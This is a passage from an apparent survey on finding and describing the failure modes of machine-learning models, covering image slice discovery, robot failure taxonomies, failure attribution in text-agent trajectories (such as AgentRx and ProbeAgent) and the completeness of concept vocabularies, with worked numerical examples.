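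None of the four rules was best everywhere. In one test, a model trained on European streets in clear daylight labelled scenes from ACDC, a dataset with fog, rain, snow and night. All four rules chose "foggy weather" and three chose "rainy weather". These sentences fitted the images, but the model did not do badly enough in fog or rain to pass the threshold. It did do badly enough at night, but only TopS chose "taken at night". The other three rules missed it because the nearest easy groups also contained night images. On another dataset, WildDash 2, the model did badly enough in both fog and rain to pass the threshold. Whether a sentence correctly describes a model's failures can therefore depend on the dataset.

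### Fifty errors in the snow

Suppose a slice discovery method returns a group of 50 errors, all on images that show snow. "The model fails in snow" fits every error in the group, but the model is right on 900 of the 1,000 snow images in the full dataset, so the description correctly predicts failure for only 10% of them.

Whether it is still useful as a warning depends on the other images. Suppose there are 10,000 images in all.

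| Errors in the whole dataset | Overall error rate | Error rate in snow | Share of all errors in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 2% | 10% | 50% |

If there are 1,000 errors in total, images with snow fail at the same rate as images overall, but if there are only 200, they fail five times as often. The second result would be useful to an overseer, although one who expected every snow image to fail would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

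A narrower description may have higher precision. If the model fails on 45 of the 60 images in which snow covers part of the sign, "snow covers part of the sign" has a precision of 75%. To find this description, someone has to compare the errors with the 900 successes, which are not in the group of 50. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes more generally that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does not do badly on all the data that fit the slice's concept.

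### What people conclude from a group

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such groups lead people to accurate descriptions. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and used pictures of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 20 groups each, and another 20 groups consisted of random errors.

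Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning or computer vision each looked at 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw the top 20 images, described where the model does badly, and marked the images that matched their description. The students wrote 180 descriptions, three for each group.

The researchers then searched the dataset for images matching each of the 180 descriptions and found at least 15 images for 136 of them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical images of the object.

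| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both algorithms produced groups with significantly more images that fit their descriptions than random groups of errors had, but only Domino's groups led to significantly more correct descriptions. The comparison may have favoured Domino, which groups images by their CLIP embeddings, because the researchers also used CLIP to find matching images.

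A coherent group did not guarantee a correct description. For the two algorithms, the correlation between the number of images that fitted a description and whether it was correct was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms, which search for sets with many errors, pick out the errors within a group even when the model does no worse on the group as a whole, as in the snow example.

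The students also described the same images differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and all three differed for 30%. Different descriptions may each be correct, but an engineer working alone would come up with only one. Several students wanted to see more than 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check a description.

### Letting people test their own descriptions

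*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for such a check. The tool shows the images of one class in two sets, those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong, and the user enters a short phrase for what the errors have in common. The tool then uses CLIP to find the images in both sets that match the phrase. It scores from 0 to 1 how well the phrase separates errors from successes, and the user can try another phrase. In the snow example, the 900 successes would lower the score for "snow".

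The tool can also use the phrase to correct the model. It splits the training images of the class into those that match, D₁, and the rest, D₂, and retrains the last layer of the network to minimise

max(L(D₁), L(D₂)),

the larger of the two average losses. The model can then no longer do well on one part by neglecting the other.

Twenty-six people without expertise tried the tool on Waterbirds and CelebA, taking an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. After retraining, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds averaged 69.8%, compared with 63.4% for the best method trained only on class labels. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the figures were 83.7% and 65.8%. These averages use the phrase from each person that gave the highest accuracy, so a typical phrase would do less well. Overall accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.0% to 84.1%.

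A phrase can lead to a successful repair without describing the failure well. The known failure group in CelebA is blond men, but the phrases that led to the best repairs included "glasses", "smiles" and "pink". The phrases with the best separation scores were mostly "men" or shades of hair, so the score is the better test of a description.

The researchers also used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 groups that the model often got wrong, such as sliding doors on cars. The model also did worse on these groups in ImageNet-V2, a test set with a different mix of images, so the descriptions also held beyond the first set. Retraining raised average accuracy on the groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues point out that the tool can help only with failures that a short phrase can describe. It also inherits CLIP's weaknesses,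 for example on medical images.

### Choosing the words before the groups

Newer methods automate both the wording and the check. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses the usual order, so the descriptions come before the groups. It does this because CLIP's embeddings mix many properties, and a cluster need not correspond to any one of them. Earlier methods sometimes described such clusters with nonsense like "a photo of skiing at sandal". In HiBug2, a language model proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, and then tags every image. The method calculates the tested model's performance on each combination of tags that occurs in at least 10 images. It drops a combination such as "snow, at night" if the tested model does better on it than on "snow" alone. Because each group includes the successes, the error rate in snow would come out at the correct 10%.

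The number of combinations can become very large. On one benchmark for object detection, HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, and with so many, some will look bad by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, who ran this comparison, use whole sentences instead, since separate tags can't easily express a relation such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes sentences from general knowledge and from captions of parts of the images. A vision-language model then answers whether a sentence fits a given part. With *z*_yes and *z*_no for the raw scores it assigns to the two answers, the strength of the match is

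*c* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)).

The method keeps a sentence only if errors become more frequent as *c* rises. This test kept a sentence about dumpsters that look like trucks and rejected "very distant cars", though it sounds just as plausible. The test uses the steepest rise in any stretch of at least five examples, so a rise could appear by chance. But a stricter version, based on rank correlation and corrected for multiple tests, did about as well.

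| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions produced | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share that matched a known failure mode | 74% | 36% |
| Share of known failure modes found | 90% | 71% |

These figures probably overstate GH-ESD's performance, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's sentences and judged the matches. The benchmark is also easier than real data. It replaces every error outside the known failure modes with the correct answer, which leaves no unrelated errors for the methods to filter out.

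Other recent work compares failures with successes from the start. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) searches clinical reports for words that are more typical of misclassified images than of correctly classified images from the same class. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that runs experiments to identify a visual attribute a classifier relies on, then tests its conclusion on new images with and without that attribute.

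All these descriptions depend on how a separate model interprets the images. Konforti and colleagues object that such a description may have little to do with why the classifier failed, and they group errors by mispredicted concepts instead.

### When the failure unfolds over time

A photograph contains all the input an image classifier receives, but a single frame from a robot's run may not show what went wrong. Grouping by image would put frames of a bowl on the floor together, even if one robot had closed its gripper too early and another had dropped the bowl on the way to the plate.

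*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) groups explanations of whole sequences of frames. Its method starts at the frame where the failure occurs and moves backwards and forwards, keeping a frame only if its CLIP embedding differs enough from that of the last one kept. A vision-language model writes a probable cause for each sequence, and a language model sorts the causes into named failure modes. *VISLIX* (2025) also explains errors one by one before summarising them, but for single images. The paper warns that the explanations can be inconsistent or hallucinated.

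A language model judged that the causes agreed with those given by experts for 76% of 100 simulated kitchen failures and 57% of 30 recordings of a physical robot. With frames taken at fixed intervals, agreement was 66% to 69% in simulation and 42% to 43% on the physical robot. Even at 57% agreement, more than four in ten causes were probably wrong, and sorting them into named groups does not correct them. Gupta and colleagues also warn of plausible but incorrect explanations.

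Even so, the groups can show where more training data would help. For a robot that navigates offices, the groups included featureless walls and thin protruding objects. Adding 40,000 training examples from such places cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while adding the same number from all over the building cut it only to 34%.

The groups contain only failures, so they don't show how often the robot passes a featureless wall safely. The recording also has to go back far enough to include the mistake. In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the decisive error often came well before any visible sign of it, so a recording of only the last few steps before the visible failure would often miss it.

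## Describing the failures of text-based agents from their trajectories

The log of a text-based agent's actions, or trajectory, usually covers the whole run, whereas a robot's recording may start too late to show the mistake. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain that each step of a trajectory records the agent's reasoning, response and action, along with the action's result. The text is readable, but a long trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of which are unrelated to the failure. Agents can also fail silently, with no error message to help the reader find an early mistake.

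### Words in the log and concepts about behaviour

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a column of sales figures and save a report. The agent computes the total, says the report is ready and stops without saving anything. The concept "stops before saving the file" describes this failure, but a word search can't find it because it concerns an action that never took place.

A program can check whether the file exists, but this shows only the outcome. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbeAgent* that a report may be missing because the computation was difficult or because the agent stopped too soon. A command to write the file may also have failed. Each case needs a different repair. Detecting "stops before saving" requires establishing that the user wanted a file, that the agent had the result and that it never tried to save it. These facts may be dozens of steps apart, but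 concept-bottleneck language models score a single passage, so most methods use another language model as the concept detector.

### Fixed lists of failure types

The simplest vocabulary for describing these failures is a fixed list. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 failure modes for systems in which several language-model agents work together, grouped into problems with the specification, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of the result. The reported agreement between annotators is a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

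People can thus apply the labels consistently, but as with the snow images, a label may still do little to explain why a run failed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that MAST's developers found verification failures to be frequent even in successful runs.

A fixed list of failures also reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Some of these agents' failures are not in MAST. MAST's "loss of conversation history" also does not arise when each agent holds its own context.

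In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use nine categories to label the step with the critical failure, meaning the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. Their annotators first marked every failure in a run, then picked the critical one. The categories include misreading a tool's output, inventing information, departing from the plan and receiving a request that lacks necessary details. The researchers annotated 170 failed runs, which took 62.5 hours. Three people independently labelled 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89.

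### Checking a run against rules

Barke and colleagues built a system, AgentRx, that tries to find the critical step automatically. It first writes rules for the run, based on the available tools, any written policy and what has happened so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a claim to check. In one example, an agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a rule that counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's number.

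Code checks simple claims like this, and a language model checks those that require judgement. Every violation goes into a log with its step number and the evidence. A judge model then reads the run, the log and a checklist of questions about the nine categories, and identifies the critical step and its category. It can dismiss a violation that the context explains.

The table compares AgentRx with a judge that sees only the run and the list of categories.

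| Source of the failed runs | Runs | Median steps | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct category, judge alone | Correct category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Samples from two older datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

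The AgentRx figures are somewhat inflated, because each comes from whichever version of the system scored best on that measure. The high step accuracy on cloud incidents is due in large part to the short runs, which have only a few steps to choose from. In the longer runs, AgentRx still missed the critical step more than half the time.

Accuracy also varied widely between categories. In the customer-service runs, a third of the failures came from user requests that lacked necessary details. A judge given both the checklist and the violations never identified this category correctly, perhaps because a missing detail doesn't contradict anything in the log.

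A real violation can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In one web task, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF, when it had not. Much later, a safety filter blocked a step. AgentRx identified the block as the cause of the failure, but the block resulted from the earlier mistake.

### Turning a run into a graph of steps

AgentScope, the system presented in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026), reorganises the whole trajectory before looking for errors. It turns each step into a short structured record of its purpose, reasoning and action, along with signals such as the agent's confidence or intention to stop. Links between the records show which steps depend on which. The researchers call this a behavioural abstraction because it keeps each step's purpose and drops most of the raw text.

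AgentScope then checks the graph against conditions that a sound run should satisfy, one for each of ten failure types. For "action mismatch", it asks a language model whether an action fits the purpose stated in the reasoning step before it. If the agent plans to save a report but calls a search tool, the condition fails. Other conditions cover repeated steps, stopping too early and overlooking information from earlier in the run. After collecting all the violations, the system selects the one that best explains the outcome.

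To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues inserted errors into successful runs to make them fail, producing 303 failures in which the step and type of the error were known. With GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, AgentScope identified the exact step in 31% of runs and the error type in 46%. A judge that had the same list of types but read the whole run at once identified the exact step in 4% and the type in 18%.

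The gap is large, but the test favours AgentScope in two ways. The researchers inserted the same ten types of error that AgentScope's conditions look for, and the published formula counts a type as correct if any predicted type matches. On older data without inserted errors, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did no better than a judge that went through each run step by step. Both found the labelled step in 25% of one set of runs. In the other set, the judge found it in 24% and AgentScope in 22%.

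### Which step caused the failure?

People mean different things by the step that caused a failure, which is part of the difficulty. The older dataset, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the task of naming the responsible agent and step. According to Bi and colleagues, its labels generally mark the first mistake, while AgentScope picks the mistake with the greatest effect on the outcome. Barke and colleagues mark the first mistake from which the agent doesn't recover. In one Who&When run, for example, the agent got past the labelled mistake by switching tools and failed only later, when it made up a file path.

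Readers also disagree when they share a definition. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators labelled failed runs independently before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models all agreed on the step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs, two of the three agreed in another 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judge models can disagree about the cause even with identical inputs and definitions.

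Another way to settle the matter is to change the step and see what happens, as Wang and colleagues did for 30 of their coding runs. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this to score diagnoses. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the environment to the moment before that step, make the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's own action five times, since it might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The score is

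repair = (success rate with the replacement) − (success rate with the original action).

The best of 13 models raised the success rate on 62 failures by 51.3 percentage points. Forcing one strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. Yet Canale and Soulis cite an earlier analysis in which always naming the last step matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases on existing datasets. A model can therefore agree with most labels this way, even though doing so would be of little use for repairs.

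Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that identifying what in a run's history caused a failure generally requires an experiment of this kind, because labeling a finished run cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the failure. They also show that restoring a run is harder than it looks. In a test with random tool failures, restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but differed from the live run in up to 20 of them, because the snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator.

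### ProbeAgent and the unsaved report

A successful replay shows that a different action would have made one run succeed. An overseer also wants to know whether the agent will make the same mistake on other tasks. Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent tests this by building new tasks around a suspected cause. It works as follows for the unsaved report.

1. **Build a valid test.** ProbeAgent starts from a benchmark task that the agent has failed and builds a new test with its own files, instructions, checker and reference solution. The reference solution must pass, and doing nothing must fail. A separate reviewer model looks for shortcuts, missing instructions and leaked answers.
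2. **Explain the failure.** The agent computes the total and stops, so the checker finds no report. A language model records what went wrong (the agent never saved the file), when (after the computation), under what condition (the task requires a file) and what would have fixed it (writing the file). The condition is the suspected trigger.
3. **Build sibling tasks.** These keep the trigger and change the setting. One sibling might ask for a database query with the result saved in another format. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a judge model decides whether the same error recurs. A wrong total or a failed write doesn't count.
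4. **Group failures by cause.** ProbeAgent computes an embedding of each explanation and links failures whose explanations are similar enough. A judge model decides many of the borderline pairs.
5. **Describe each group.** A language model might propose "computes the result but stops without delivering the required file". The description must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. If it doesn't pass, the group remains without an accepted description.

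Linking similar pairs of failures can create groups that are too broad. Suppose one agent forgets to save a spreadsheet (A), another forgets to save a database result (B), and a third tries to save its result but the write fails (C). Suppose also that the similarity scores are 0.80 for A and B, 0.60 for B and C, and 0.30 for A and C. ProbeAgent links A to B and B to C, so all three end up in one group even though A and C have little in common.

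To prevent this, the method requires

d_in − d_out ≥ μ,

where d_in is the average similarity within the group and d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it. The researchers set μ to 0.02 for their main analysis. In the example, d_in is 0.567. If the closest outsider has a similarity of 0.56, the difference is only 0.007 and the group fails. The system removes the weakest link, between B and C. The group of A and B now has a d_in of 0.80 and a d_out of 0.60, so it passes, and the description about stopping without delivering the file fits both members but not C.

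### Does the mistake happen again?

Of the methods for text agents described here, only ProbeAgent tests an explanation on new tasks, called siblings. Huang and colleagues classify an error as a behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none.

The search produced 239 explanations, of which 119 reached sibling testing within the budget.

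| Result of the sibling tests | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| It met the criterion for recurring behaviour | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Only 94 explanations had enough sibling runs to be judged. About half of the errors they described never recurred, and about a fifth met the criterion. An explanation that sounds convincing for one run can therefore be poor at predicting errors in the next.

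The criterion is also more lenient than it sounds, because a sibling counts even if the failure recurs in only one of several attempts. Here is an invented result for the unsaved report.

| Sibling task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query a database, save the result | saves | stops before saving | saves | yes |
| Add up invoices, save a summary | stops before saving | stops before saving | saves | yes |
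| Analyse a log, save a table | write fails | saves | saves | no |

Two of the three siblings count as showing the error, so it is classified as recurring behaviour, although it happened in only three of nine attempts. Conversely, an error that occurs in 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of never appearing in nine independent ones, so a "task-specific" verdict may only mean that the error is uncommon.

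The tests also do not show that the suspected trigger causes the failure, because every sibling task contains it. An agent that often stops too early might do so whether or not the task requires a file. Matching tasks that ask for the total in the chat instead would help to show whether the file requirement matters.

### What the 536 descriptions contain

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. ProbeAgent generated 347 test environments from 14 starting tasks and collected 1,244 explained failures, which it sorted into 565 groups. It found an acceptable description for 536 of the groups.

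ProbeAgent's descriptions are more specific than fixed categories. In a comparison on 961 failures, the category "incomplete" contained 264, which ProbeAgent spread over 163 groups. These included two kinds of failure that an engineer would repair differently. In one, the agent planned the necessary action but never carried it out. In the other, it kept researching until the run ended and never created the file.

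However, the 264 failures in 163 groups average fewer than two per group. Across the full set, 361 of the 565 groups contain a single failure. A description of one failure may be accurate, but it can't show that several failures share a pattern, so only the other 204 groups can count as failure modes in the sense used here. Raising μ from 0.02 to 0.05 increases the number of groups from 565 to 659. Only 161 groups have a link to a sibling test, and 33 of those contain evidence of recurring behaviour.

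Two annotators checked 30 failures that ProbeAgent had assigned to a group. For each, they judged the assigned description and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. With so few failures, the true rates could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The sample also left out failures that matched no description, so these rates don't measure how many failures the descriptions miss.

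A larger check used language models in place of the annotators. The researchers held back a quarter of the 961 failures, had one model assign them to descriptions, and had a judge compare each failure with a member of the chosen group. The judge confirmed 91.8% of the assignments. The group-level constraint clearly matters, because without it agreement fell to 78.0% and 650 of the 961 failures merged into one group. Judging borderline pairs appears not to matter, since a version that skipped this step and used a single similarity threshold scored 92.1%.

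GPT-5.6-sol, a language model from OpenAI, built and reviewed the tests, explained the failures, wrote the descriptions and served as the judge. If it gets a kind of failure wrong, it may repeat the mistake in the explanation, the description and the check. The human study provides some independent evidence, but the annotators didn't judge the sibling tests.

The tests can also be faulty. The reviewer rejected 638 candidates that had passed the automatic checks, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. When the researchers inspected 20 of the environments, they still found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. An agent may fail such a test by adding a space where the checker doesn't expect one. A model-based classification of 940 failures attributed only 1.9% to formatting, but it may miss some of the faults that people found.

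### Sorting past failures and forecasting new ones

The description "stops without delivering the required file" sorts finished runs well, but an overseer can apply it only after the agent has stopped. To forecast failures, the overseer needs a condition that is visible earlier, such as "the task requires a file", and needs to know how often the agent fails when that condition holds. The overseer can't get this rate from ProbeAgent's counts, because ProbeAgent searches for failures and builds more tasks to reproduce them.

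Other methods predict failure from the run itself. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each step to a type of activity, such as "search" or "edit", and draw a diagram of which activities follow which. The diagrams have only 7 to 43 states, so a person can read them. Statistics for each state predicted failure on held-out runs with an AUROC of up to 0.94.

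Such a score may come largely from recognising difficult tasks, as with the robot policy that nearly always failed with the moka pots. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within each task, because it makes the same prediction for every attempt at a task.

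This kind of predictor scored up to 0.945 across the researchers' larger datasets. Monitors that watched the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when the researchers compared attempts by the same model at the same task. Scores improved later in the run, but stopping a run early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only at scores of around 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks are hard can still help an overseer decide which ones to give the agent, but not whether to interrupt the current attempt.

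Canale and Soulis also compared explaining a failure with preventing it. In their live test, a supervising model watched a run without knowing how it would end and could replace one action, just before an irreversible step such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures after the fact but the weakest of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. Some drop is expected because a live supervisor sees less and has fewer chances to act. But the change in ranking suggests that a model's skill at diagnosing finished runs does not reliably predict how well it will anticipate failures.

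## Failures the concept vocabulary cannot express

ProbeAgent's language model can describe a failure in any words. Most other methods choose from a fixed vocabulary, which may lack the concept needed to describe a failure. Sometimes the gap is visible, such as when the search for a missing precondition ends with an empty set. More often, a method returns the best description its vocabulary allows, and the reader can't tell that anything is missing.

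### How much a vocabulary can reproduce

Completeness is how far a vocabulary suffices to reproduce the behaviour in question. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure it by making a network decide from concept scores alone. They rebuild one layer's activation from the scores, pass it through the network's remaining layers, and train the rebuilding step to make the answers as accurate as possible. If A_c is the resulting accuracy, A_m the network's own accuracy and A_r the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

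η = (A_c − A_r) / (A_m − A_r).

Suppose a driving policy either brakes or drives on, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The policy is right in 90% of cases and the rebuilt version in 82%, which is 40 and 32 percentage points better than guessing. The score is 32/40, or 0.8. In one of Yeh and colleagues' own tests, four concepts scored 0.97 for a network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy.

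The score applies to the whole set of concepts rather than to each one. Yeh and colleagues describe a network whose answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. Someone who doesn't know whether one of the concepts is present can only guess the answer, so leaving out a single concept lowers the score from 1 to 0. *CBM-Bench* (2026) removes individual concepts in order of importance and then restores them, which shows how few of them account for most of the performance.

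### Complete for the task, incomplete for the failures

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and succeeds in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a version rebuilt from concepts makes the same decision in 960 cases. The 40 cases where they differ may be spread evenly over the policy's successes and failures, or they may all be failures.

| | Spread evenly | All among the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reproduced | 960 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 |
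| Failures reproduced | 48 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Accuracy of the rebuilt version | 91.4% | 99.0% |
| Completeness score | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The vocabulary in the right-hand column misses four-fifths of the failures but still gets the higher score, because Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the correct answers instead of the network's own decisions. There are only two actions, so whenever the network is wrong and the rebuilt version disagrees with it, the rebuilt version is right. A vocabulary that leaves out whatever misleads the policy can therefore score higher than a complete one.

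Comparing with the network's own outputs avoids this problem but still averages over all cases. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define incompleteness as the smallest root-mean-square error with which any function of the concepts can reproduce the outputs. They prove that, for concepts discovered inside a network, this error is at most *L* times the error in reconstructing the activations, where *L* is an upper limit on how much the later layers can amplify a change. If the reproduced output is off by 1 in the 40 cases above and exact elsewhere, the error is 0.2 over all 1,000 cases but 0.89 over the 50 failures. The guarantee holds for any set of inputs, so an engineer can apply it to the failures alone.

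Another option is to make failure itself the target. Plain accuracy won't do, because always predicting success is right 95% of the time here. Balanced accuracy, *B*, averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a predictor gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The failure version of the score is

η_fail = (B_c − 0.5) / (B_m − 0.5),

where B_c is the best result from the concepts and B_m the best from the full input or activation. AUROC can take the place of *B*. Ahmed and colleagues' published AUROCs then give MIND's vocabulary a score of at least 0.95 on all three sets of OpenVLA tasks, although its notes named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A vocabulary can thus be nearly complete for predicting when a policy fails and still lack the words for what it did wrong.

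### Glare on a wet road

Suppose a driving agent fails only when there is glare and the road is wet. Out of 10,000 trips, 1,000 have glare. Roads are wet on 20% of trips, with or without glare, so the agent fails 200 times. If the vocabulary contains "glare" but not "wet road", the best available description is "fails in glare".

| Description | Precision | Recall | η_fail | Uncertainty about failure removed |
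|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in glare | 20% | 100% | 0.92 | 49% |
| Fails on wet roads | 10% | 100% | 0.82 | 34% |
| Fails in glare on wet roads | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

The rule "fails in glare" is correct only when the road is also wet, so its precision depends on how often roads are wet. In a dry region where 2% of trips are on wet roads, its precision is 2%. For the same agent on a rainy coast, it might be 60%. An overseer who learned the rule in one place would misjudge the agent in the other.

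The failure score of 0.92 reflects little of this, because 800 false alarms are a small share of 9,800 successes. The last column is stricter. It follows *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which calls a vocabulary complete if the input adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known. Here the answer is whether the agent fails, and knowing about the glare removes about half of the uncertainty. Precision is still the easiest of these figures for an overseer to use.

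In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a missing concept in a task with a known rule. A concept bottleneck model was trained to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, partly by whether their feet were pointed or flat. The training pictures showed six of ten kinds of foot, and the vocabulary had one concept for each of the six. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four kinds.

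| Accuracy with every listed concept corrected | Unseen kinds of foot | Familiar kinds of foot |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary with six kinds of foot | 77% | 92% |
| Vocabulary with "pointed" and "flat" | 91% | 93% |

With the incomplete vocabulary, about two-thirds of the errors were on robots with unseen feet, for which all six foot concepts were false. An engineer could notice that pattern and suspect a missing concept, but no combination of the six concepts distinguishes a new pointed foot from a new flat one.

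### Looking for the gap

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a test for missing concepts. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. A dive towards the Earth's centre brings a traveller closer to both poles, which this person cannot explain without the concept of depth.

The test compares pairs of named concepts with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations. It weights each comparison by how much the directions affect a separate classifier's answer. If two named concepts point the same way but a third direction aligns with one and opposes the other, the three relations conflict. The score is the size of that conflict.

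The researchers tried this on sarcastic headlines, leaving out the intensity of sentiment, and on photographs of gulls and terns, leaving out the wing pattern. In both cases, omitting the third concept increased the conflict between the other two, but the increase was barely significant (p = 0.0488). The researchers had picked the missing concepts because their correlations conflicted, so the experiments don't show that the test can find an unknown gap. In their model, a missing concept that is unrelated to the named ones produces no such conflict, so the test would probably miss the wet road.

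The same model shows how much a gap can cost. Let *S* be the strength of the signal that the named concepts carry, including what they reveal about missing concepts through correlation, and let *N* be the strength of everything else that affects the answer. The best possible accuracy from the named concepts is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(*S*/*N*).

If *S* and *N* are equal, accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however well the detectors work. The formula assumes normally distributed concepts that add up linearly, so it doesn't cover a failure that requires two conditions at once.

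### Missing from the description or from the agent

The driving agent might detect that the road is wet and handle it badly, or its camera might not show wetness at all. More training could fix the first problem, but the second requires another sensor. The overseer needs the concept "wet road" in both cases.

Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, try to tell such cases apart from behaviour alone. They call a feature that the agent cannot observe a blind spot. Their model assumes that the agent fills in a missing feature with a guess, then takes the best action for the world as it imagines it. With probability *η* (execution noise, unrelated to the completeness score), it acts at random instead. For a list of blind spots *b* and recorded behaviour *D*, Bayes' rule gives

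P(*b*, *η* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *b*, *η*) P(*b*) P(*η*).

In one test, an agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. Errors that occur whenever the object is red suggest colour blindness, whereas errors scattered over both colours suggest noise. After 100 observations, the method assigned a probability of 70% to the correct answer, that colour was the only blind spot, but it estimated the noise at 40% instead of the true 10%. Estimating the noise still helped, because a version with the noise fixed at 1% attributed random errors to blind spots that didn't exist.

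The method also worked to some extent on people. Participants prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were errors. The salt and sugar accounted for 7 percentage points, and other causes for 17. The method identified exactly the two confusing locations for about 30% of participants, compared with 0.2% by chance.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the observer knows every relevant feature and which actions are acceptable. An observer without the concept "wet road" could not discover that the agent lacks it too. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the agent's activations might find a concept that people never named. But it can't find one that the agent never represents, so the words for that blind spot have to come from outside the agent.

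A probe can find a concept in a network's activations even when the concept is in a form that the network has not learned to use. One of the networks that Skirzyński and colleagues tested represents each concept as a vector instead of a single score. A probe trained on the robots with unseen feet could read their foot shape from these vectors with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on the familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unseen ones.

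### Why a longer list is not always better

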